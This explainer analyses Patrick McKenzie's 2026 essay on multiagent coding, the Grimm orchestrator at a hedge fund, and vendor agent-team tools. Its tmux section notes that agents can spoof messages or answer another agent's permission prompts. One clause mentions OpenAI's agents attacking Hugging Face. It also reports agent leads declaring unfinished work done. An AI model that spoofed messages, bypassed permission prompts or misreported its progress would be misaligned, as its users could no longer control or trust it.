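# Patrick McKenzie's essay "Multiagent coding is the future"

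## What McKenzie's essay says

In multiagent coding, several AI coding agents work on software at the same time and can pass work or messages to one another. A coding agent is a language model run in a loop, with tools that let it read, write, run and test code. Anthropic released Claude Code, one of the best known, in February 2025, and OpenAI's Codex followed a little later. By autumn 2026, some programmers had switched from using one agent at a time to directing teams of them.

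On 24 November 2026, the software entrepreneur and writer Patrick McKenzie published *Multiagent coding is the future* on his blog, Kalzumeus Software. He argues that going from one agent to many is as big a change as the earlier shift from people writing code to language models writing it. The summary of his argument below draws on the essay's introduction, its section on San Francisco and the first part of the section "Modern coding tools are extremely capable".

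### McKenzie's background

McKenzie grew up in the United States, moved to Japan after college and worked for Japanese companies for six years. In 2006, on nights and weekends, he started a business selling Bingo Card Creator, a program that makes printable bingo cards for teachers, and by 2010 it earned enough for him to quit his job. He then ran a service that sent appointment reminders, and later Starfighter, a company that made games to identify talented programmers. He next spent six years at the payments company Stripe, much of it in marketing and communications. He left full-time work there in early 2023 but remains an adviser. He writes *Bits about Money*, a newsletter on finance and technology, and hosts a podcast called *Complex Systems*.

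McKenzie stopped programming for a living some time ago. He writes that he "didn't make it to thirty as an engineer", and that coding agents drew him back. This slightly limits how far his experience carries over to others, because someone whose main skills are now writing and running businesses gives up less by handing the code to agents than, say, a compiler specialist would. He became convinced about using *many* agents through Grimm, an in-house tool at a hedge fund he consults for. He discloses that the fund owns a large stake in Anthropic.

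### How one coding agent works

A language model takes in text and produces more text. By itself it cannot open a file or run a program. The programmer Simon Willison, in *How coding agents work* (2026), describes a coding agent as a harness around such a model: software that supplies hidden instructions and a set of tools. The work then goes like this:

1. The programmer types a task. The harness joins it to the standing instructions and to a description of each tool (read a file, change a line, run a command), and sends all of it to the model.
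2. The model generates text. If the text contains a request for a tool, the harness runs that tool.
3. The harness adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation to the model again.
4. The loop goes round until the model produces a reply with no tool request in it.

In *What is agentic engineering?* (2026), Willison writes that agents "run tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The basic mechanism involves little more than that, and a programmer can write a crude version quickly, but the refinements matter. In *Components of A Coding Agent*, Sebastian Raschka says the surrounding software matters as much as the model in many real uses. He thinks this helps explain why a model can seem much more capable inside Claude Code than in a plain chat window.

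Resending the whole conversation costs money because providers bill by the token, which is a word or piece of a word. The model keeps nothing between calls, as Willison's guide explains, so the harness has to resend everything each time. If every turn adds 2,000 tokens, the conversation is 100,000 tokens long after 50 turns, but the harness has sent about 2.5 million, because it sent the first turn fifty times, the second forty-nine times, and so on. Providers charge less for text at the start of the conversation that they have already processed. Even with that discount, a long job eventually fills the context window, which is the amount of text a model can take into account at one time.

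A coding agent is more capable than a chatbot that prints code because it can run what it has written, which Willison calls its defining characteristic. It can try its program, read the error message and try again. This loop works best when the agent has a definite standard to test against, usually a test suite, which is a collection of automatic checks that a program must pass. Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, had a coding agent speed up Liquid, his company's template software. Liquid has 974 such tests, without which nobody could have known whether a faster version still worked. About 120 automated experiments produced 93 saved changes, and the software ran 53% faster on its benchmarks.

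When the code is ready, the agent or its owner usually submits it as a pull request, a proposed change that someone checks before it becomes part of the code base. Willison considers it bad manners to file a pull request you haven't reviewed yourself, because that leaves the checking to a colleague. Even one agent can produce code faster than its owner can comfortably read it, and running ten makes the problem worse.

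### What changes with several

The simplest way to use more agents is to open more windows. These parallel agents run at the same time but do not communicate. In *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory*, Oskar Groth (2026) describes a normal day of working this way as a Mac app developer. He had one agent fixing a bug, another building a feature, another working on the website and another helping with marketing, and none of them could see the others. When a bug report came in, he copied it from the customer support conversation into a new coding conversation. He also had to remember which agent was changing which part of the code so that their work did not overlap.

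In summer 2026 OpenAI's Codex app began letting one conversation start others and send them messages. Groth used this to set up an orchestrator for each project, an agent that starts other agents, gives them work and acts as his main point of contact, but builds nothing itself. (A subagent is an agent that another agent starts for one part of a task, with its own context window.) Groth reports that his agents made more commits (saved changes) to one of his apps in two weeks than he had made in five years. Commits are a poor measure of value, and he says that he is now the bottleneck.

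Splitting a job can save tokens as well as time. In the example above, two agents that each take 25 turns would send about 1.3 million tokens in total, roughly half of what one agent sends over 50. But they save this much only if neither needs to know what the other is doing. Messages between them add text to process, and any misunderstandings mean redoing work. Most of the dispute about multiagent coding is about how this extra work compares with the gains, which probably depends on how easily the job divides into independent parts.

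### The argument in order

McKenzie begins with a month he spent, about a year before the essay, working intensively with the AI coding tools Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. It was obvious to him almost at once that the "production function" of software engineering had changed. Economists use that term for how much output a given amount of labour and capital yields. He says that some very talented engineers disagreed with him and were wrong.

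McKenzie links here to *My AI Skeptic Friends Are All Nuts*, a June 2025 post by Thomas Ptacek, who had co-founded Starfighter with him. In the passages that Willison (2025) selected on his blog, Ptacek complains that gifted programmers are doing by hand, "out of spite", work that language models already do better. He responds to worries about quality by saying that programmers have always been responsible for what they merge, whoever or whatever wrote it, and that reading other people's dull code is part of the job. On employment, he replies that programming has always consisted of automating other people's jobs away. The post drew 695 comments on the forum Hacker News within two hours. Ptacek later explained that he had wanted to break up a stale and uninformed argument more than to convert anyone. The blog Ludicity responded with *Contra Ptacek's Terrible Article On AI*, whose author claimed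 to have tried hard not to be "the guy that hates AI" and endorsed another critic's verdict of "shoddy reasoning".

McKenzie's verdict on that quarrel, "they were wrong", is too quick. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said, in a remark that Willison reposted in February 2026, that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". If he is right, a sceptic who tried an agent in June 2025 and found it unreliable was correct at the time, and was wrong only to expect that it would stay unreliable. Also, the passages from Ptacek are about whether language models are useful to a programmer at all, so someone could agree with them completely and still doubt that twenty agents are better than one.

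McKenzie grew impatient with running a single Claude Code session because he spent too much of his time waiting for the model to finish. He tried running two or three, about as many as he could sensibly handle in a terminal (the text window in which programmers type commands), and did his own programming and code review while he waited. At the hedge fund he saw people handling far more sessions, and concluded that he had been wrong to fill the waiting time with his own work. He writes that you don't really understand multiagent development "until you fire yourself from writing code or operating terminals".

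McKenzie's reason is the same one companies have for employing managers. A programmer may still be more skilled, faster or more familiar with the project than any one agent, though McKenzie wouldn't bet on that lasting. But there is only one programmer, and the number of agents can be "almost arbitrarily high". Any attention the programmer still gives to programming would therefore be more valuable if it went into managing. Finding a good developer to hire takes weeks, but a short text message to the tool's manager process gets a new agent working in a few seconds, and starting ten takes about as long as starting one.

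The weakness of this argument is that it depends on how much of the programmer's attention each agent needs. Suppose, using invented figures, that an agent gets half as much done in an hour as the programmer would, and needs six minutes of the programmer's attention in that hour. One person can then keep ten agents busy and get five times as much done as by coding alone. If each agent needs thirty minutes of attention, one person can keep only two busy and gets no more done than by coding alone. How quickly a new agent can start doesn't change either result.

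McKenzie expects multiagent coding to shake the software industry and "the general way people do knowledge work". He doesn't think the AI companies have made good products around it yet, and he guesses at why. They may be collecting data from previews that are switched off by default, waiting for outside experimenters to settle on an approach, or nervous about swarms of capable agents acting on real infrastructure. The last guess refers to the attack by OpenAI's agents on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

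He then considers whether code written this way is any good, and objects to the term "vibe coding". Karpathy coined it in February 2025 for prompting a model to write code while you "forget that the code even exists". Some people now use it for any code a model writes. Willison, in *Agentic Engineering Patterns*, thinks this is a mistake, because there should be a word that distinguishes unreviewed, prototype-quality code from code somebody has brought up to a professional standard. McKenzie credits the term with giving the industry permission to experiment, but thinks the talk around it convinced both engineers and outsiders that agents could produce only toys.

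He contrasts that with Stripe, where agents write thousands of the pull requests merged each week, and with ports, which rewrite existing software in another programming language while keeping its behaviour the same. Ports have a terrible record. The US tax agency, the IRS, has been trying to modernise its central record of individual taxpayers, the Individual Master File, since at least 2001, and appears to have given up on a target of 2030. Part of the trouble is that the old system keeps changing while the new one is being built. McKenzie argues that agents shorten the project, so the old system has less time to change. His examples are the port of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, to the language Rust, and some parsers for HTML, the language of web pages, that were largely written by agents.

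### Claims that can be tested separately

McKenzie runs several claims together, and they could easily turn out to have different answers.

- **Many agents beat one.** A fair test would give one agent and several agents the same model, the same task and the same budget. It should also include parallel agents that cannot communicate. Otherwise a good result might show only that more attempts are better than fewer.
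- **The number of agents can grow almost without limit.** As a statement about how many a person can start, this is true for anyone who can pay. The interesting question is whether the fiftieth agent adds anything. Ten agents make 45 pairs that might get in each other's way, and a hundred make 4,950. An orchestrator cuts down the number of conversations, but then has to keep track of everybody's work itself.
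- **Managing agents is a better use of a person than programming.** This could hold for one person and fail for the next. It could also hold in the morning and fail by late afternoon.
- **The AI companies have no good product for it yet.** This claim will date fastest, and much hangs on the word "good". Groth built his system on a feature that OpenAI had already released, although he had to write down the working method himself.
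- **Agent-written code can be rigorous.** One agent is enough to test this.
- **The change will reach the whole industry, and other knowledge work after it.** This is a forecast, and it needs evidence on costs and adoption that a few enthusiasts can't supply. Groth does run orchestrators for marketing and customer support as well as for his apps, which is at least a small sign that the method isn't confined to code.

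Testimony on the value of managing agents is mixed. In an October 2025 comment that Willison (2025) reposted, Gergely Orosz, who writes a newsletter for software engineers, said he felt that working with several agents comes very naturally to most senior engineers from large companies, because they have long spent their days reviewing other people's work between interruptions. That fits McKenzie's picture well. But Groth quotes a developer who runs up to ten agents on most days and finds that "by the end of the day my brain is fried". Steve Yegge, a programmer who has built multiagent tools, reports needing more sleep, and Willison passes on his estimate that four hours of agent work a day is a more realistic pace. None of these people measured anything. Still, Yegge is an enthusiast, and his complaint is about the limits of a person's capacity to manage agents, which McKenzie's argument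 needs to be plentiful.

### Two kinds of evidence

Nearly all of the public evidence that McKenzie cites bears on rigour. Thousands of merged pull requests a week at Stripe must involve many agent runs, but the number would look the same if every agent worked alone. A successful port shows that agents can port software, but not that they needed to work as a team. Andreas Kling, who leads the Ladybird web browser project, used Claude Code and Codex to move its JavaScript engine to Rust in about two weeks, and would have expected the work to take months by hand. The port produced about 25,000 lines of code, and its output matched the original's exactly. Kling said a human directed the work throughout, with hundreds of small prompts. This strongly supports McKenzie on rigour, but such close steering is nearly the opposite of firing yourself.

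McKenzie supports the claim in his title with his own experience with Grimm and the argument about management. The experience is real evidence, but both the number of agents and the quality of the models changed between his month with single agents and his time with many. In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (2026), Willison dates one turning point to the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, exactly a year before McKenzie's essay. With that model, Claude Code got things right by default for him for the first time. He dates another to June and July 2026, with Claude Fable 5, the first of a class of models that can solve most problems by brute force if they have a clear goal and the necessary tools. Someone who struggled with one agent in late 2025 and was delighted by twenty in late 2026 might also have been fairly pleased with just one in late 2026.

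The same difficulty affects other first-hand accounts. In *From one Claude Code session to a team of agents*, RJ Corwin (2026) describes going within a year from working an hour a night on a single feature of his computer game to running agents on several machines around the clock and producing about eight finished pull requests a day. He organizes the account by model release, explaining what each new model made possible and what problems it brought. He may well be right that the team of agents helped, but readers can't tell from his account how much of the gain came from it.

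McKenzie's remedy also goes further than his complaint requires. Waiting for a model to finish is a good reason to run more agents in parallel, but those agents wouldn't need to communicate. The case for letting agents talk to one another is clearer in Groth's account, where the problem was that all information had to pass through him.

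## Grimm, the hedge fund tool behind the essay

Grimm is the in-house orchestrator at Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that bets on rapid progress in AI. McKenzie came across it on a trip to San Francisco and "swiftly fell in love", and it convinced him to use many agents. His post on Kalzumeus Software appears to be the only public description of it.

He writes there that, in short, Grimm "puts 2-100+ Claudes in a devbox". A devbox is a computer set aside for development, often a rented server, and the Claudes are copies of Anthropic's model working as coding agents that can message one another. The user reaches them through a web page that runs over tmux, a program that keeps many terminal sessions open at once. The user can also text a manager process to start more. The name is a play on Anthropic's Claude Fable models, so the name, if not the tool, probably dates from summer 2026 or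 later.

Grimm works with the rest of the fund's software machinery rather than replacing it. McKenzie writes that it assumes nothing about how a company tests and releases its code, who reviews it, or what it runs on. The agents get instructions for working with a company's setup from plain text documents, which they can write themselves when a user asks.

### Passing messages through tmux

Programmers used tmux long before coding agents existed. They can connect to a distant computer, start a long job inside a tmux session and disconnect. The job keeps running, and they can come back later to look at it. Each session has a name, and any program running under the same user account can type into the session or read its screen. That is enough to build a messaging system, because a coding agent such as Claude Code runs in a terminal and waits for text, which can come from a person or another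 program.

Suppose one agent is writing a parser and another is writing tests for it. These four commands, all standard in tmux, would connect them:

```
tmux new-session -d -s tests claude
tmux send-keys -t parser -l "From tests: an empty file crashes you"
tmux send-keys -t parser Enter
tmux capture-pane -p -t parser
```

1. The orchestrator runs the first command, which opens a background session called "tests" and starts Claude Code in it. It opens another called "parser" in the same way, and types a task into each.
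2. The testing agent discovers that an empty file crashes the parser. Since it can run commands, it runs the second and third, which type a sentence into the other agent's session and press Enter.
3. The parser agent takes the sentence as a message from its user. If it is busy, the message waits.
4. The parser agent fixes the bug and replies by the same method. Meanwhile the testing agent or the orchestrator can run the fourth command, which prints whatever is on the parser agent's screen, to see how far it has got.

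A web page can use the same commands to show each session's screen in a browser and send the user's input to that session. McKenzie's "web UI over tmux" probably works something like this.

The method is crude and fails in predictable ways. The receiving agent can't tell another agent's message from its owner's unless the message carries a label, and any agent can write any label. If the receiving session is showing a yes-or-no question, the keystrokes go to the question. It is safer to put messages in files or a database, where they leave a record, and to use tmux only to type a short notice that a message has arrived. Gas Town, an open-source orchestrator by Steve Yegge that McKenzie links to, has both a mail system and a way to nudge agents through tmux.

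Messages between agents also add up, because every turn resends the conversation so far. If an agent sends a 200-token announcement to a hundred others and each then works for another 30 turns, the announcement adds about 600,000 input tokens, before any discount for repeated text. This is a good reason to send most messages through a manager that passes on only what each agent needs.

The single machine also limits the number of agents. The language model runs on the provider's computers, so agents waiting for its output put little load on the devbox, but they also have to run tests. If a test suite occupies the whole machine for two minutes and each of a hundred agents runs it six times an hour, they need twenty hours of machine time every hour. The fund could buy a bigger machine or run the tests elsewhere, but McKenzie's "almost arbitrarily high" number of agents depends on someone having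 solved this problem.

McKenzie has not said publicly whether Grimm's messages travel as keystrokes or through files, or whether the manager process is itself a language model. He also doesn't explain how Grimm stops two agents from editing the same file, or what the agents may do without asking a person. Another company could fairly easily copy the basic arrangement of sessions, messages and a web page, but whether it could expect the same results would depend on these details.

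### Instructions in English

Above all, McKenzie seems to like that he can change how Grimm behaves by telling it to. He compares it to Smalltalk, the Ruby REPL and Jupyter notebooks, which all let a programmer alter a program or try out pieces of it while it runs. In Grimm, "the programming language is English", and an instruction can apply once or persist.

McKenzie's example instructions to Grimm are mostly small. When Grimm gives him a time, it should add the Pacific time in brackets so he can see whether New York is in trading hours. When he asks about a Japanese company, it should give him the documents in Japanese, but when it writes about one to a coworker on his behalf, it should look for English sources with the same information. The right source depends on who will read the answer. In ordinary software, somebody would have had to foresee that and build in a setting for it, but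 McKenzie could just add a sentence when he noticed it.

Companies on the Tokyo Stock Exchange mostly have four-digit codes. Nintendo's is 7974, which McKenzie complains "doesn't scream 'Publishes Mario'" to him, so he wants the company's name after the number. The lookup needs only a table of codes and names, which he reckons an intern could set up in 15 minutes or less. It is harder to tell when 7974 is a code, since it could also be an account number or a quantity of shares.

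In the order "Sell 7974 shares of 7203", 7203 is Toyota's stock code and 7974 is a quantity, but 7974 is also Nintendo's code. A program that adds a name after every number in its table would produce "Sell 7974 (Nintendo) shares of 7203 (Toyota)", which is worse than useless on a trading desk. A rule that skips any number followed by "shares" would fix this order, but it would also skip 7974 in "7974 shares fell 3% on Tuesday", where the number does mean Nintendo. Years can also be mistaken for codes, since 1928 is the code of the housebuilder Sekisui House. Each new rule fixes some sentences and breaks others, because a number's meaning depends on the whole sentence and sometimes on the conversation before it.

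If a spreadsheet has a column headed "ticker", these problems don't arise, and ordinary code is cheaper and more reliable. Before language models, programmers could handle free text by collecting labelled examples and training a classifier to tell codes from quantities, but that was too much work just to save one consultant from looking up Japanese tickers. A language model already makes this sort of distinction well enough that the user can request it in a sentence.

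The model will sometimes get a name wrong where a lookup table wouldn't, though, so for anything that matters, it's sensible to have the model decide whether a number is a ticker and take the name from the table.

McKenzie tells Grimm that many small pull requests carry overhead, and that agents doing quick fixes should coordinate and submit them together every few hours. If a reviewer lost ten minutes to interruption for each of 24 small fixes in a day, the interruptions would take four hours. Submitting the fixes in three batches would cut that to half an hour, although the reviewer would have just as much code to read.

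To do this, the agents have to hold back finished work, agree which of them collects it, combine the changes, test them together and resolve any conflicts. They also have to judge what counts as a quick fix. A one-line change to a trading limit should probably not be bundled with seven spelling corrections, so a scheduler would need to consider more than the number of lines changed. Batching also makes urgent fixes wait, and if something breaks after the bundle goes in, it takes longer to find which change caused it.

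McKenzie asks Grimm who at the company knows the reconciliation subsystem best, then tells it to route all of that day's work to that person. (Reconciliation in finance means checking that two sets of records agree, such as the fund's and its broker's.) An agent could make a decent guess from the code's history, which records who changed each file and when. That guess will get worse if agents write most of the changes under people's names, because the history will then credit people with code they may not have read. The person chosen may also not have time for all of the day's work.

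Batching is the only one of these examples that needs several agents. One agent with a file of standing instructions could add the Pacific time, name the tickers, choose the sources and find the reviewer. An orchestrator helps because McKenzie can state a preference once instead of repeating it to every agent he starts. But most of what he describes is a case for software that people can adjust in plain language, which would be just as useful to someone with a single agent.

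### How much one user's report can show

McKenzie reports no measured output from Grimm, no defect rate and no comparison with another way of working. "2-100+" describes what the tool can run, which may be very different from what people at the fund usually run. His account supports the modest conclusions that a small firm built an orchestrator its staff use, and that an experienced person who had stopped programming for a living found it much better than his previous way of working.

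The essay can't show why Grimm worked better for McKenzie than the two or three terminal sessions of Claude Code he had juggled before, because Grimm gave him both a web page and more agents. If the terminal limited him, a good web page showing twenty agents that never communicate with each other might have helped him nearly as much. Other people had also worked out habits and written instructions before he arrived, and a newcomer who installs an orchestrator at home gets neither.

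The fund is also unusually small and new. According to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*, a November 2026 article based on *Financial Times* reporting, it has about 30 employees, up from eight in a June regulatory filing. It has existed only since 2024, so its own code must be fairly new, and everyone who understands a given part of it is probably easy to reach. A bank with thousands of programmers and software from the 1980s would be a much harder test.

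The fund could learn a lot with little effort by switching off messages between agents for two weeks, changing nothing else, and comparing how much finished work survives review and how many bugs turn up afterwards. Perhaps someone there has done this. McKenzie may also know figures he isn't free to publish, since Grimm is a client's internal tool.

### The fund's stake in Anthropic

McKenzie discloses that the fund has a stake in Anthropic and writes that its thesis is "long AI", meaning the fund makes money if AI companies do well. He himself holds no individual positions in AI companies.

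Press reports conflict on whether the fund still had that stake when he wrote. The confusion began in the last week of July 2026, when the fund urgently needed cash. *Situational Awareness sold its Anthropic stake at a 20% discount* (Dina, 2026) retells a *Wall Street Journal* reconstruction of that week. Anthropic must approve transfers of its privately held shares, so the fund couldn't hold an open auction and had to approach firms that already owned some. On Wednesday 29 July it went to Sequoia, Greenoaks, Michael Dell's family office and the New York firm XN, offering a 20% discount with a twelve-hour deadline. It was negotiating separately with Citadel, Ken Griffin's investment firm, which bought most of the fund's publicly traded shares.

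Despite the headline, those details describe an offer, and reports from before and after the article say the fund kept the shares. Two days after the offer, the Chinese financial site 中财网 published *AI天才基金巨亏后清仓 仍紧握50亿Anthropic股份* (2026), whose title means roughly that the fund had liquidated after huge losses but was still clutching $5 billion of Anthropic stock. On 19 November, five days before McKenzie's disclosure, Hedgeweek also put the fund's current stake at an estimated $5 billion.

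The fund most likely kept all or nearly all of its stake. It could have sold everything and bought it back, but Anthropic would have had to approve both transactions, and there is no sign that it did. A small sale is harder to rule out, because both $5 billion figures are rounded estimates. The unchanged figure doesn't prove much either way. As of July, Anthropic's latest funding round had valued it at $965 billion, and by November it was aiming for about $1.4 trillion in a stock market listing. At that price, an untouched stake would be worth about $7.3 billion. Hedgeweek expects the holding to gain substantially from the listing, which suggests that its $5 billion figure uses an older price.

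Hedgeweek puts the fund's total assets at a little over $10 billion, so nearly half of that may be Anthropic shares. The fund would do extremely well if companies everywhere began running a hundred Claudes per programmer.

McKenzie's account seems more likely to reflect ordinary bias than an attempt to please a client. A blog post is unlikely to move the price of a company worth a trillion dollars, and he told his readers about the stake. But consultants rarely publish a list of what is wrong with a client's internal tools, and someone who works with AI enthusiasts will hear more about what went well. Presumably he wasn't paying for the tokens either, which makes it easier to love a tool that can start ten agents with one text message.

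The fund is also linked to Stripe, McKenzie's former employer and one of his main examples of rigorous work by agents. Stanciuc (2026), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value*, names "the Collison brothers" among the backers who put up roughly $225 million. Patrick and John Collison founded Stripe, which processes essentially all of the revenue of McKenzie's own firm. These ties don't cast doubt on Stripe's published numbers, but Grimm and Stripe come from the same circle of people and money, so their agreement about agents is somewhat weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected sources would be.

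### The Claude bill

In *AI-Driven Hedge Fund Spends $49,315 a Day On Claude*, Duprey (2026) reports that the fund was spending $23 million a year on Anthropic's models as of 30 October and, more recently, $18 million a year, a figure he attributes to the fund. The daily figure in the title is $18 million divided by 365. The article, published on the investing site 24/7 Wall St., is the best public source for these numbers, which is a reason to treat them as approximate.

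Duprey says the money pays for help with picking stocks, and he doesn't break it down. Some of it may pay for Grimm, but we don't know how much, so dividing the total by the number of agents or pull requests would give a meaningless price. The fund could have moved work to a cheaper model or done less research, so the cut from $23 million to $18 million isn't evidence that it has become less interested in multiagent coding.

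The $18 million total comes to $600,000 a year for each of about 30 employees, more than many software companies pay a senior engineer. It is less than 0.2% of the fund's $10 billion in assets. People who work there can afford to start agents on a whim, unlike most programmers.

### The fund's losses in 2026

Situational Awareness is also known for a large loss. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the fund in 2024 and named it after the long essay on the future of AI that he published that year. In a letter to investors dated 24 November 2026, the same day as McKenzie's post, he reported that the fund had lost 65% after fees in the third quarter. Dina (2026), in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*, adds that it was still up 88.5% for the year to the end of September, because it had gained so much in the first half. The Chinese report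 of 31 July put that first-half gain at as much as 439%, which would have turned $100 invested in January into $539 by July. Losing 65% of that leaves about $189.

The press blames borrowing. Duprey reports leverage of up to four times the fund's own money, and Stanciuc gives about the same ratio. An investor with four dollars of shares for every dollar of its own loses everything when the shares fall by 25%, and lenders demand repayment well before that. Shares in some of the AI infrastructure companies the fund had backed fell by more than 25% within a month, although Duprey points out that their businesses were growing fast. Two of them, the cloud company Nebius and the memory maker SK hynix, reported increases of 571% in revenue and 632% in profit, but their shares still dropped by between 27% and 51%. The lenders called in their money, and the fund had to sell.

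The fund's 65% loss and 439% gain don't show whether Grimm is any good. Grimm helps people write software, and the fund lost money by borrowing to buy shares that then fell, which it could have done with software of any quality.

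## Multiagent tools from OpenAI and Anthropic

Situational Awareness built Grimm for its own staff, so other programmers can follow McKenzie's advice only with tools they can buy or build. He thinks the AI companies haven't made good ones yet. When he published that on 24 November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both already selling tools in which one agent could start others, give them work and collect the results. He was partly right that these tools weren't good yet. Anthropic's agent teams are still an experiment that users have to switch on, and its more ambitious Projects had reached only some customers. But a one-man software company already relied on the simpler messaging features that both firms had released over the summer.

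### What the companies had released

OpenAI's *Introducing the Codex app* called the desktop app a "command center for agents" and said the main difficulty had shifted from what agents can do to how people direct and supervise them, a view close to McKenzie's. Each agent had its own conversation, called a thread, and the app grouped threads by project. The threads couldn't see one another, so at first the app was just a convenient way to run agents in parallel. According to OpenAI's *Working with Codex*, most Codex users run several tasks at once, for example with one thread cleaning up a spreadsheet while another drafts a project tracker.

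OpenAI's summer 2026 update let threads start and message one another. Groth remembers that it got little notice, and daniel mac8 told other users about it in *Killer new Codex feature that went unannounced*. In July the Codex app became the new ChatGPT desktop app, according to 机器之心's *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026), a Chinese account of how Codex recovered from a poor start. Codex had more than 5 million weekly users in June, and by October Codex and ChatGPT for Work together had more than 40 million. Those totals include people who only open one thread, so they are weak evidence of how many use an orchestrator.

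Anthropic added messaging between Claude Code sessions in the first week of August, according to its release notes, *Week 32 · August 3–7, 2026* (2026). The feature is on by default. If an agent makes a change that breaks something another session is building on, it can warn that session without the user copying anything across. A busy agent reads the message between tool calls, and an idle one starts work on it. An agent can also ask to be notified once, when another session on the same machine next becomes idle, so it doesn't have to keep checking.

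Projects, which Anthropic relaunched on 17 September, is probably the closest thing either company sells to Grimm. The user has one conversation with a coordinator, which divides the work among threads. Each thread is a separate Claude Code session on Anthropic's servers, with its own copy of the code. *Claude Code推出Projects*, a report by 鲍 for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, gives the example of a company whose server, website and mobile app have separate code bases that all use an outdated interface. The coordinator starts a thread for each code base. The threads make the change, test it and file pull requests, and the coordinator tells the user which to merge first. If two threads have changed the same lines, the user gets an ordinary merge conflict.

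On the day of McKenzie's essay, customers on Anthropic's business plans couldn't yet get the new Projects. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rebuilds Claude Projects So One Chat Runs Your Work in Parallel* that Anthropic opened the beta to them six days later and will switch Projects on automatically for eligible Team accounts on 9 December. Individual subscribers have been getting it in stages since September. So this part of the essay began to go out of date within a week, although Projects is still in beta.

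Cursor, whose coding tool McKenzie also used in his first month with agents, has a product called Projects too. Its coordinator writes no code and directs other agents, thousands of them if necessary. Cursor reports that new users merge 30% more pull requests, while people who mainly work in Projects merge six times as many. The 30% is the more useful number, because the people who mainly work in Projects were probably busy already or had a lot of work that splits easily, such as the migrations of a few hundred pull requests that Cursor mentions.

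### How an agent team works

Agent teams are the most elaborate of these tools, because the agents can organise part of the work among themselves. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* explains the procedure:

1. The user switches the feature on in the settings, describes a job and asks for teammates. The session the user is typing in becomes the lead.
2. The lead starts the teammates. Each is a full Claude Code session with its own context window. It loads the project's standing instructions and a prompt from the lead, but not the lead's conversation, so the lead has to pass on anything else that matters.
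3. The lead puts tasks on a shared list. A task can depend on others, and no teammate can claim it until those are complete. Claude Code locks the file while a teammate claims a task, so two of them can't take the same one.
4. Teammates write to each other by name. Every agent has a mailbox, which is a file on the user's computer, and Claude Code delivers whatever arrives there.
5. A teammate that finishes sends the lead its final answer, and the lead combines the results.

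This avoids the worst problems with typing messages into tmux sessions. Claude Code labels each message as coming from another agent, not the user, and no message can answer a permission prompt. Anthropic applies the same rules to messages between ordinary sessions. If the user has forbidden an agent to do something, it can't get around this by asking another agent to do it.

Other parts are unfinished. Teammates sometimes fail to mark a task as complete, which blocks the tasks that depend on it. The lead sometimes starts building things itself instead of waiting, or treats the team's work as finished when it isn't. Teammates that edit the same file overwrite each other's work. When a user resumes a closed session, the teammates are usually gone, but the lead may still try to message them. A user can have teammates submit a plan before they change anything, but Claude Code approves each plan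 as soon as it arrives, without the lead reading it.

McKenzie guessed that the companies might be collecting data from previews that are off by default, and agent teams fit that description. On 14 November, Anthropic's *Claude Code Documentation Map* still listed a step for enabling them. His guess doesn't fit messages between sessions, which by then had been on by default for more than three months.

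Anthropic also recommends far fewer agents than McKenzie's "almost arbitrarily high" number. It advises starting with three to five teammates for most work, and suggests three even for a job with 15 independent tasks. For work that has to happen in sequence, or that keeps returning to the same files, it recommends a single session or subagents. Anthropic sells tokens, and bigger teams use more of them, so its advice to keep teams small is more believable. However, it gives no measurements to support the advice, which applies to a team with one lead, where no teammate can start its own team. Several layers of orchestrators might be able to manage more agents.

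### Groth's orchestrators

Groth's setup has several layers. He started using orchestrators in the Codex app at the end of August 2026, when he wrote down his working method as instructions for each project to adopt. Each project's orchestrator opens a visible thread for each piece of work, and the threads send it their questions and any follow-up work they find. The orchestrator brings these to Groth in its own conversation and keeps a list of current priorities on GitHub, where he stores his code.

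At first he also needed a way to see which threads were waiting for him, so the agents put a coloured dot in each thread's title: green if a pull request was ready for his decision, yellow if the thread needed information from him, and red if it was stuck. He has since dropped the dots because the Claude app already shows each thread's state. McKenzie suggested that the companies might be waiting for outsiders to work out how to do this, and in this case a company's product made the home-made dots unnecessary.

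Groth worked this way in Codex for about a month, and it went fairly well, though he still often opened individual threads to sort things out. At the end of September he moved to Claude Code and Anthropic's new model, Opus 5.5. He didn't use Projects, which then ran only in the cloud, because his agents need his Mac to build and test Mac apps. Instead he ran the same arrangement with local sessions that message each other. By mid-November Anthropic's documentation had a section on running a Projects thread on one's own computer, so he may no longer need the local sessions arrangement.

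He publishes weekly commit counts for Backdrop, one of his apps:

| Weeks in 2026 | How he worked | Commits per week |
| :- | :- | :- |
| 5 January to 6 September | One thread at a time | About 10 on average, 144 at most |
| 7 to 27 September | Orchestrator in Codex, from 9 September | 65, 92 and 82 |
| 28 September to 4 October | Moved to Claude on 30 September | 225 |
| 5 to 11 October | Orchestrator in Claude | 1,516 |

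The big jump came when Groth changed the model, about three weeks after he introduced the orchestrator. His best week with one thread at a time, in March, had more commits than any full week with the orchestrator in Codex. He writes that the setup stayed the same and "the model made the difference". He means that Opus 5.5 is much better at delegating and following up, which would support using orchestrators with a good enough model. But a better model would also have helped him with one thread, and he didn't try Opus 5.5 that way.

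Some of the rise must also come from changed habits. Before September he often worked for a day or more before committing anything, and his agents apparently commit all the time. Pull requests are a slightly better measure than commits, since each is supposed to be a finished change. Backdrop merged 478 in two weeks, and Sensei, another of his apps, merged 662 in five days. He is the only person at the company, so even working twelve hours a day on nothing else, he would have had about five and a half minutes for each Sensei pull request. In his current system, a fresh agent reviews the changes before they are merged.

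The system now also has a top-level orchestrator above the ones for Backdrop, Sensei, marketing and customer support. It does no project work itself, but sends new jobs to the right orchestrator, follows up on stalled work and gives Groth a digest each morning. Each agent below the project orchestrators is responsible for one outcome, such as a bug fix or a marketing goal, rather than for a file. Groth defines an outcome as "a result worth independently prioritizing and accepting".

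Groth calls himself the bottleneck before and after these changes, but his role is different now. The orchestrators pass information between the agents, and his diagram of the system shows him supplying taste, direction and money. He alone still decides whether a feature is worth having, and the agents can finish features much faster than before. Starting more agents would only add to his backlog of decisions.

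### How much attention seven agents took

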